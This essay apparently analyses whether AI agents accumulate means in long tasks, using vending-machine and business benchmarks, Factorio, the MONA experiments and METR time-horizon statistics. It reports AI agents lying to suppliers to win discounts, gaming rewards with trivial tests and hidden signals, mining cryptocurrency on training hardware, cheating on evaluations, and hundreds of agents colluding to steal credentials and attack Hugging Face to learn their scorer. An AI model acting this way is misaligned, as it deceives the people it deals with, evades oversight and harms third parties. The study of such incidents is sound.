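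The onboarding argument concerns knowledge, which differs from other resources in ways that limit what the argument shows. An agent that reads a project's code and documents invests early, but this material came with the task, so the agent doesn't need an acquisitive strategy. Reading a file also doesn't stop others from using it, as taking over a processor does. New employees also gain passwords, a budget and colleagues who will help them in their first month, but their employer grants most of these and can withhold them. Whether an agent on a month-long task could get such things depends on what the people running the task allow and how well they secure the rest.

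## How do agents fare where early investment decides the score?

METR's tasks give an agent little chance to increase the resources it starts with. In a few other tests, the agent's main job is to increase the money or raw materials it is given, and its score depends on how well it does so. The best models can now run a small simulated business at a profit for a year, though they earn only about a quarter of what the test's designers think is possible. When three leading models started real businesses in late 2026, all of the businesses lost money.

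### A vending machine and $500

Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, released Vending-Bench in 2025, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and a machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders goods by email, moves them from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs the agent $2 a day, and its run ends if it can't pay on more than ten consecutive days.

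The score is the bank balance after one simulated year. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, so a good manager keeps buying for most of the year and then sells off what is left. Andon Labs also built in problems it had encountered while running real machines. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

At first, the agent can reinvest only money. The $500 buys a few hundred drinks and snacks, and the revenue from those buys more. But one machine can sell only so much to the people who pass it, so this kind of growth soon stops. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, assuming a profit of $206 a day for 302 days. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* also gives the $63,000 figure. Task B would likewise produce a flat daily profit once the worker reached a cap.

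After the first few weeks, then, the most useful means are probably knowledge of what sells and access to cheap, honest suppliers. If the machine sells 40 drinks a day at $2.50 each and the supplier charges $1.40, the daily profit is $44 before the fee. A supplier who charges $1.00 would raise it to $60. If the agent lost a whole day's sales while finding that supplier, it would recover the lost profit in three days. Finding the supplier on day 6 would add about $5,700 by the end of the year, while finding it on day 303 would add about $1,000.

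A Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports a price gap of that size, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 bargaining weakly and paying 40% more for the same goods. It also placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. It finished 12th with $9,628. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515.

Competition lowers the returns in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location and can undercut one another. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 on its own and $10,530 against two rivals. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 fell from $9,235 to $8,094, and xAI's Grok 4.7 from $10,537 to $7,930. These averages come from only four games, but the drop makes sense, since a cheap supplier is worth less to an agent that has to pass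 the saving on to customers.

### Losing track and buying badly

An agent can do poorly because it invests badly or because it forgets what it is doing, even if it has a good plan for its money. In the original Vending-Bench, forgetting seems to have been the main problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested had runs that derailed because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops.

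xAI's Grok 4, which led the original test for a while, seems to have won mainly by carrying on. Aigazine reports that it kept selling for 324 days, or 99.5% of its run, and reached an average net worth of $4,694. OpenAI's GPT-5 came second with $3,579. Grok 4 sold 4,569 items to GPT-5's 2,471. If both started with $500, Grok 4 gained about 92 cents for each item it sold and GPT-5 about $1.25. So Grok 4 had the thinner margin, and its lead came from selling nearly twice as much.

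Andon Labs finds that the best models in the second version use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. Seeking good prices is a form of investment, and keeping its benefits takes memory. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an agent can have only about 69,000 tokens in view at a time, and the software trims the rest. An agent that finds a good supplier in January and doesn't write it down may have to find it again in March.

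Fable 5.2 had memory lapses and paid too much. It also knew it was taking a test and remembered reading the paper about it. When a supplier closed, it suspected a set-up, and it thought customers' complaints were test questions. Andon Labs thinks its reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score. Still, an agent that doubts its suppliers are real has less reason to invest in its relationship with them, so the score may understate how well Fable 5.2 would do in a business it believed was real.

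Other agents got better prices by lying. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competitor that it was already getting the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them. A final balance therefore partly reflects whether an agent is willing to lie. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, though, since GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs.

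Final balances don't show how much an agent invested early or when it stopped. They also can't distinguish a bad decision from a memory lapse, because either may affect the balance months later. Wang and colleagues looked for similar delays in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents on other tasks, mostly question answering. The first error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the gap between that error and the visible failure was typically 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

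Restoring the agent's memory to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. If business runs are similar, bad plans do more harm in them than lost information, but this inference is weak because none of the 95 runs involved a business and an AI model did the annotating.

### Machines that make machines

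The computer game Factorio is closer to the model of compounding growth than a vending machine, which can't be used to make more vending machines. A player starts by mining ore by hand, builds machines that mine and smelt it, and uses the output to build more machines and research better ones. In 2025, Jack Hopkins, Mart Bakler and Akbir Khan turned the game into a test called the Factorio Learning Environment, where an agent plays by writing short Python programs.

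The test has two settings. In one, the agent gets a fixed stock of materials and must build a factory that makes a given product. In the other, it starts on a new map and builds the largest factory it can over thousands of steps, and its score is based on the value of what it produces. The agent can reinvest nearly everything in the second setting, including ore, machines, electricity and technology.

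Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models tested in the open setting and was the only one that regularly spent resources on research. Its production score rose by about half after it installed electric mining drills. Gemini 2.0 spent a long stretch making hundreds of wooden chests by hand, which added a little to its score at each step but didn't speed up later production. None of the models managed more complex production, such as making electronic circuits automatically. They were also poor at arranging machines in space and recovering from errors, so a model might identify a bigger factory as worthwhile and still be unable to build it.

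These models are now old, and their scores are little guide to what current ones could build. The result is still informative about time horizons, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon of only about 29 minutes was evidently long enough for it to discover that better equipment is worth investing in.

### Fifteen real businesses

In December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real money. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business got $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents could start sub-agents, but no human could help them. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something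 a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service, which must have kept it from using some services. Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales but lost more than twice as much money as Astra.

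A 77-hour limit penalizes investments that take longer than that to pay back. Suppose $100 of advertising brings in $10 of profit a day. After 77 hours the business has earned back about $32 and appears to have lost $68, but after 30 days it is $200 ahead. An agent that spends nothing would rank above this business at 77 hours but below it at 30 days. The published losses don't show whether any of the 15 businesses was on such a path, and with only 12 sales among them, probably few were. Still, the ranking mainly reflects who spent least, so it is weak evidence about which model invests best.

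It does show that the simulated results don't carry over easily. In Vending-Bench 2, customers want drinks from the first day, and the agent's job is to supply them cheaply. Here the agents had to find something people wanted, which takes the kind of judgement METR's researchers found lacking when they asked models to design new evaluations.

### Long to run, easy to decide

Vending-Bench 2 is very long by number of actions. A run simulates a year of selling snacks and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens. A conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026) gives about 2,000 turns, compared with 75 for a typical task in two well-known tests of coding agents and 175 for the hardest coding, cybersecurity and science tasks. A run takes 40 to 200 times as many actions as Rein estimates for METR's longer tasks.

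Most people would need a minute or two for each decision, such as whether to reorder cola or answer an email about a late delivery. Wang and colleagues also describe the decisions in the original test as simple, although its runs exceed 20 million tokens. They add that the length of a run partly reflects the agent's mistakes, since repeated failures can turn a task that needs 20 operations into one that takes 80.

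So the length of a run doesn't always match its difficulty for people. *The Horizon Gap* separates three things that are easy to confuse: how many decisions a task requires, how much text a model can read at once, and whether the system keeps information for later. Vending-Bench 2 requires many decisions and depends heavily on keeping information. An agent with good notes could do well at it with a fairly small reading window and no great skill at any single step, whereas an agent that can solve a hard programming problem in 30 actions may never have had to remember something for 2,000 actions.

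### Do models with longer horizons earn more?

Few models have both a published time horizon and a score on one of these tests. METR says on its page that it has no horizon for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 because it has limited capacity to test new releases, although all three have run the vending machine. The table lists six models for which horizon and score can at least be compared. The first three took the original Vending-Bench and the other three took the second version, so earnings can't be compared between the two groups.

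| Model | Test | Average final result | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | Original | $4,694 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Original | $3,579 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Original | $2,077 | About 1 hour 20 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Second version | $15,515 | About 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Second version | $9,619 | 11 to over 270 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Second version | $8,018 | 12 hours |

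*tdko's Shortform*, a running set of comments on METR's results, gives the horizons for Grok 4 and GPT-5 (tdo, 2025) and, in a later comment, for Opus 4. GPT-5 had the longest horizon of the three but earned less than Grok 4, and Opus 4 came last on both measures. Horizon and earnings therefore put two of the three pairs of models in the same order. A random ranking would agree at least this well half the time.

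The second group is no clearer. Opus 4.6 is the only one of the three models with a horizon from METR's regular estimates, and that estimate is very uncertain. Astra's figure comes from news coverage of METR's November update, which used a different set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many tasks that METR would not endorse any figure for it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three possible figures for Sol, which are about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. Whichever figure is used, the models' order by horizon differs from their order by earnings. With the first, Sol has a slightly shorter horizon than Opus 4.6 but earned more. With the other two, it has a longer horizon than Astra but earned much less.

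Over the two years or so that both kinds of test cover, models with much longer horizons have generally earned more. METR estimates horizons of about 5 to 6.5 hours for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of them was in the top ten of Andon Labs' September leaderboard, where Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon, was eighth.

But newer models are better at most things. Andon Labs' straight-line fit to the record scores on Vending-Bench 2 shows a rise of $822 a month, while the longest time horizons have doubled every few months. Any two abilities that improve with each generation will rank old and new models in the same order, even if the abilities are otherwise unrelated. A test for a more specific link would have to check whether models with longer horizons earn more than others of about the same age and general ability.

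The nearest thing to such a comparison points the other way, with a clear advantage in technical work bringing no advantage in business. In METR's study of a fixed research task, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. In the vending machine test, AI Engineer's slides show Fable 5 finishing below GPT-5.5, which Andon Labs lists at $7,524, about $500 less than Opus 4.6. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, averaged only $5,422. However, how much a model speeds up a researcher isn't the same as its time horizon, and if Fable 5 was as suspicious of the test as Fable 5.2, that may account for some of the gap.

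Other reversals are weaker evidence. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less on average than Opus 5, but Andon Labs gives a margin of error of $2,094 for Opus 5. Differences of that size between neighbouring models could easily be luck, since each average comes from five or six runs.

A specific link between the two kinds of test is still plausible, because an agent that loses track of its task does worse on both. The link should have been strongest in the original Vending-Bench, where forgotten orders ruined many runs. As the best agents become able to stay on track for the whole year, differences in their earnings will depend more on how well they buy and bargain, and METR's tasks involve no bargaining. The link may therefore be getting weaker, although six models are far too few to confirm this.

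The record is also growing linearly, while time horizons are growing exponentially. At $822 a month, the record would take nearly five years to rise from $16,484 to the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn. Over the same period, time horizons would double about 13 times if they kept doubling every 131 days. Neither trend is a safe forecast, but if both continued, time horizons would soon be growing much faster than the record.

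### No human completion time

None of these tests has a human completion time. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year whoever runs it, the businesses with real money ran for 77 hours, and an open game of Factorio has no end. The human comparisons that exist measure money rather than hours of work. The $63,000 figure comes from a calculation, so nobody has shown that a person would earn it. A chart for the original Vending-Bench included a human result, and Aigazine reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking model finished above it.

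Without a human time, there is no value of t to put into METR's formula, so these results can't raise or lower a model's time horizon. They also can't show whether tasks that take people longer offer more to accumulate. An agent could double its earnings from the vending machine without changing its horizon, and a doubled horizon wouldn't necessarily stop it from overpaying for cola.

Andon Labs could measure a human completion time by setting a target, such as a balance of $10,000, and timing people until they reached it, but the number might be misleading. Suppose one person spends five minutes on each simulated day and reaches the target after 300 days, which takes 25 hours of work. Another spends 20 hours finding excellent suppliers, then five minutes a day, and reaches it after 100 days. The second person invested better and made the money three times as fast in simulated time, but a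 time-horizon study would record them as slower because they worked for more than 28 hours.

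## Do agents acquire means in tasks that are short for a person?

A training experiment at Google DeepMind shows that agents can learn to use the first step of a task to improve their position, even when the task has only two steps. In two incidents outside controlled experiments, one at Alibaba and one at OpenAI, agents took computing power or access that nobody had offered them. These incidents are weaker evidence about task length because nobody measured how long the agents' tasks would take a person.

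### Two steps are enough

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. It then writes a program, and gets more reward for each of its own tests that the program passes. Another model rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The problems are from Mostly Basic Python Problems, and a programmer could probably solve most of them in minutes, though that is a guess based on their difficulty, not a measured time.

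Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it. With it, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The easy tests were means in a loose sense, since the model made them in one step and used them in the next, but they raised its score while making it worse at the assigned task.

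An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose thorough tests earn a reward of 1 in the first step and lead to a program that earns 0.6 in the second, while easy tests earn 0.9 and lead to a program that earns 0.95. Easy tests earn more over both steps, 1.85 compared with 1.6. If training counts only the current step, thorough tests earn more, 1 compared with 0.9. With a discount factor γ on the second reward, easy tests earn more when 0.35γ > 0.1, or when γ is above about 0.29.

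Farquhar and colleagues also trained the model with their own method, which bases each step's training only on that step's reward. The problems and rewards were the same, and the model still tried easy tests during training, but it didn't learn to rely on them. Its programs did better on the held-back tests. The task had two steps in both cases, so the difference came from whether a step's training also counted later rewards.

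In a second two-step task, the useful resource was information. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the summary. In the synthetic data, the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so knowing the nationality was useful in the second step. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary.

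The researchers also varied how far ahead an agent optimised in a simple grid. The agent earned one point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per move. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera first could score twice. The second point was worth any detour of fewer than 100 extra moves. On the same grid, only the agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera. A task has to be long enough for both the preparation and the reward, but two steps can be enough.

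Farquhar and colleagues built these environments to contain flaws that a model could find during training. They told the programming model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. Trial and error can explain the results without any plan or general tendency to acquire things, because a model that happens to write easy tests gets more reward and so writes more of them. This limits what the experiment shows about agents' motives, but it still shows that ordinary training can teach a model to take an early step that increases its later reward, even in a tiny task.

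### Computing power diverted during training

The Alibaba incident happened while a team was training ROME, a language model that uses tools to do programming work. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a break-in or a faulty setting, but the traffic recurred over several runs, at times when the model was calling tools and running code. The team concluded that the model had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, although the task prompts had not asked for this and the tasks didn't require it.

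The account of the incident omits the tasks involved, the number of steps and how long a person would need to complete them. Most of ROME's training tasks were software problems with automatic tests, and the team notes that the stage in which a model attempts its tasks may last hundreds of seconds. That figure measures the model's time rather than a person's, so the incident can't be counted as a short task for a person.

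Mining seems unlikely to have helped with the task or the score. The model earned reward only if its work passed all the tests. Even if a processor could mine $2 of currency a day, it would produce about 1.4 cents in ten minutes, and the model would have had to find a use for the money before the episode ended. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training but identifies no goal that it served.

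The training method suggests a more mundane explanation. The team divides each attempt into chunks, each running from one tool call to the next. When an attempt succeeds, training credits every chunk with the final reward, multiplied by a discount factor once for each later chunk. With a discount factor of 0.95, an action ten chunks before the end gets about 60% of the credit, whether or not it helped. If a model started mining and then solved its task, training would therefore reinforce both.

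This could explain why the mining recurred, but not how it began. The model may have imitated descriptions of real break-ins, in which attackers often use other people's servers for mining. It may also have run software that contained a hidden miner, although the team saw in its logs that the model had started the relevant steps itself. Knowing who received the currency would help decide between these explanations. The incident shows that an agent can divert resources within a short episode, but not that the agent gained anything by doing so.

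### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on 898 cybersecurity tasks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks, each of which gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to turn that vulnerability into a working attack inside a test environment. The agent proves its success by submitting a secret string called a flag. In the published tests, which had a two-hour limit, the two best models solved 157 and 120 tasks. Their successful runs took 50 to 55 minutes on average and made roughly 225 to 257 model calls.

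These tasks are probably not short for a person. Wang and colleagues describe such work as difficult even for security researchers. The closest human figure comes from *CVE-Bench* (2025), a different test based on web applications. Its developers needed five to 24 person-hours to reproduce and exploit each vulnerability. Many of the tasks also have no human completion time. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

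OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and meant them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

The agents acquired one another's notes and code, wider internet access, login credentials and access to private data at Hugging Face. They also obtained administrator credentials for an internal OpenAI system. Most of these means were reusable, and many agents could use them at once.

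Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned them full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended vulnerability, and they wrongly assumed that OpenAI was running it. Much of what they acquired over the next few days was meant to pass this check, so it could not have improved their scores.

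Looking for more means made sense, however, given what the agents believed. If an agent believes the direct route is closed, it expects that working directly would never finish the task, so acquiring anything that might open another route looks worthwhile, even if the task would have been short had the direct route been open.

METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

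| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

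The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The attack was therefore aimed more at the score, which the agents misunderstood, than at the assigned task.

The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials come closest to instrumental convergence. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something interesting. But its researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the classifications, was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident.

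Agents with little budget left sometimes risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, so they weren't gathering means only for their own goals. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but METR's investigation didn't cover the question. The agents also didn't use every means available to them. One considered using email credentials it had found to ask a dataset's owner for access, but it asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea when one objected.

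The number of participants also overstates how many agents independently decided to seek access. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, but participation rose sharply only after one agent had shown that the first stage worked. Many were following another agent's lead. METR studied only agents that had used the message board, so its findings don't show how the others behaved.

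### A drive to acquire, or a drive to pass

Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) treats the incident as "exactly what has been predicted" on several levels. Agents with a narrow goal sought broad access, as the instrumental convergence thesis suggests.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses whether AI models might seize computing power inside AI companies, suggests that models would take whatever access seemed likely to get them a passing result, without valuing access in general. This is because developers train them to be very aggressive about solving the problems they are given, or at least about convincing people that they have solved them.

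Under both explanations, an agent stuck on an impossible task will look for other means. They differ more when the agent can solve its task and satisfy the scorer honestly. A general tendency to acquire might still lead it to gather extra means if that took little effort, whereas a drive to pass would give it little reason to. Agents with impossible tasks usually began the cheating at OpenAI, so the narrower explanation, a drive to pass, seems to fit that incident better. It fits the mining at Alibaba badly, because mining didn't help the model pass anything, but an accident of training could account for the mining.

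Agents also cheat on tasks that take people a long time. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes cheating in some apparently successful runs on its long tasks. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's figure of 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. Cheating needn't involve acquiring anything, and without a matching figure for short tasks we can't tell whether length makes cheating more common. If agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, they would cheat more on harder tasks, whatever the length.

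### Means that cost very little

In all three cases, the means were readily available. Easy tests took no more steps to write than thorough ones, and ROME's processors were already running. At OpenAI, the first agent to find something could pass it on to hundreds of others with almost no effort.

Means that take a long time to acquire can be worthwhile even for short tasks if many agents share them. Suppose one agent spends 20 hours developing a tool that doubles the speed of work, and 700 agents use it. That is about 1.7 minutes of development per agent, so the tool saves time overall if each agent has more than about three and a half minutes of work. An agent working alone would need a task of more than 40 hours for the tool to save time. A task's human completion time doesn't show how many agents might share such a tool.

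## Can a task's structure be read from success rates, and what would show it directly?

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, but many kinds of task would produce the same success rates, including some where preparation is well worth the effort. One simple explanation is that long tasks are chains of steps, with the same small chance of a fatal mistake at each one. If so, long tasks might all be like Task A, where preparation is never worth the effort.

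### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model of this kind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, credits Ord with observing that a constant hazard rate explains Kwa and colleagues' data well. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails at a given point in a task, given that it has not failed before. If it is constant, each agent has a half-life, much as a radioactive substance does, and its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

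p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds at 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Its chance of failing is about 1.15% for each minute of human time.

The table compares this with METR's logistic curve for the same horizon, using the β of 0.86 from earlier.

| Human completion time | Success with a constant hazard | Success on METR's curve |
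| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

The two curves also differ at high success rates. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. This agent reaches 98% on tasks of up to about 1.7 minutes if the hazard is constant, but only up to about 39 seconds on METR's curve.

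Even if the constant-hazard model fitted perfectly, it would not show that tasks are sequential. Suppose a task has 60 parts, the agent gets each one right 98.9% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The agent's chance of success is about 50% whether each part depends on the last or all 60 could be done at the same time, because in both cases it is the product of the chances for each part.

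The model also leaves out similarity between steps, which made a tool worth building in Task C but not in Task A.

### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates decline during a task. Other analysts had reached similar results by fitting Weibull curves, p = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Fergus Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

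A falling hazard would be relevant to accumulation because we would expect it if agents spent the early part of a task getting things that made later failure less likely, such as a good set of tests or an understanding of the code.

Zhao argues that time-horizon data can't support Ord's conclusion because they compare different tasks, not longer and shorter versions of the same task. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are familiar to an agent and half are unfamiliar. The agent has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of five hours on familiar tasks and 20 minutes on unfamiliar ones. Its overall success rate is then about 50% on one-hour tasks, 39% on two-hour tasks and 33% on three-hour tasks.

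The hazard doesn't fall in any of the tasks. Treating these figures as the progress of a single task would make it seem to fall steeply, from a 50% chance of failure in the first hour to 22% in the second and 14% in the third. This happens because nearly all the agent's successes at longer lengths are on familiar tasks. Demographers described the same effect in death rates in the 1970s. Frail people tend to die first, so the risk of death in a whole population can rise more slowly with age than it does for any one person. Ord mentioned the possibility of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

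Zhao proves that any METR curve with a β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. It could also come from tasks whose hazards rise or, with a β of 0.86, from tasks whose hazards fall slightly. β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons, so those curves don't show whether hazards rise, fall or stay constant. In Zhao's model, only a rising hazard can produce a β above 1. Zhao estimates a β above 1 for 15 of 32 AI models in METR's earlier data, including GPT-5 at 1.11, but for only one of 20 in the January 2026 data.

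### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs contain information that the curve lacks. If the hazard within a task is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at two hours of similar work. In the example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 76% of familiar one-hour tasks and 1.6% of unfamiliar ones. The average is 39%, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks.

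If the hazard rises during each task, the agent does better on the second run than this rule predicts, and if the hazard falls it does worse. Zhao describes the direction with a number k, which is below 1 for a falling hazard, 1 for a constant one and above 1 for a rising one. The chance of succeeding twice at length t equals the chance of succeeding once at length 2^(1/k) × t. For an agent with a β of 0.86, attempting tasks as long as its 50% horizon, this gives:

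| Hazard within each task | k | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls slightly | 0.86 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rises | 2 | 50% | 43% |

The differences are small, so measuring k requires many tasks and several runs of each. METR has published records of tens of thousands of runs. Zhao cites an analysis of them by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which four runs in a row have a 50% chance of all succeeding. With a constant hazard, the ordinary horizon should be four times that length. On average it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long, which suggests that hazards rise.

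Zhao's own analysis did not find a falling hazard with 95% confidence for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data, the hazard appeared to rise. That result held when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, to guard against shared technical problems that could make runs succeed or fail together. The evidence from the January 2026 suite is less robust. Nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising hazard when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when the analysis included only tasks on which METR had timed people.

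A rising hazard within a task could mean that mistakes build up, as they did when agents had to repair code on top of their own earlier changes. It could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time. To tell these apart, researchers would have to observe agents on the same task at several lengths, such as its first quarter, its first half and the whole task. Zhao also has to assume that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. That is doubtful for METR's suite, which drew its shortest tasks and many of its longest from different sources.

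This evidence doesn't show whether tasks reward accumulation, because a hazard measures the risk of failure, not the time saved by investment. An agent might write a tool that halves the remaining work and still become more likely to fail towards the end, because the tool has a fault or the agent has lost track of earlier decisions.

### Different results at the same length

Success rates vary too much among tasks of similar length for length to indicate structure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and never at another third. Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain this, because METR's curve predicts 95% success only for tasks about 30 times shorter than the agent's horizon, which for GPT-5 means under five minutes. When ErnestScribbler included uncertainty about human times in the analysis, the confidence intervals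 for horizons widened by only 14%.

Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If task length alone set the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So an agent's chance of success depends heavily on which task it gets, even among tasks of the same length.

They estimated how hard each task is for AI from which systems solve it, much as examiners work out the difficulty of exam questions from pupils' answers. They found that human time predicts this difficulty well across METR's suite as a whole, except between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely changes with human time.

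Nguyen and Fithian also gave each system an ability score based on its results across the whole suite. Once rescaled, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved method. This suggests that METR's figure works largely as a general score for ability at software tasks, expressed in minutes. A rising score shows that a system can do harder tasks, but those tasks could be harder because of obscure knowledge, long chains of steps, poor feedback or something else.

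Human time predicts success less well in some other fields. METR found little correlation between human time and success on video-understanding tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant work.

Success rates also vary widely by type of work within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

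Any difference in length between the task types is a poor explanation for the gap on its own. With a β of 0.86, the inference tasks would have to be about 17 times as long as the checks to produce it. It is also unclear whether the harder work offers more to accumulate. Checking training runs is repetitive, so a script for one run may work for many others.

### Counting the necessary actions

Researchers can work out what a task requires before any agent attempts it, instead of inferring its structure from success rates. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this in HORIZON, a benchmark that covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of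 eight actions, from the search to the checkout, even if a less efficient agent uses more.

Counting the steps in a task's shortest solution avoids mistaking an agent's failures for the length of the task. An agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one simple step still has a short task. But someone has to know the shortest solution, whether from an expert's demonstration, a program that solves the task or a formal specification. Nobody can count the steps for an unsolved research problem.

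HORIZON also measures compositional depth, the largest number of nested sub-goals or decisions on any path through the task. A task of the form "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of three, while a plain sequence of any length has a depth of one. Task A has the lowest possible compositional depth, although its sequential depth is 24.

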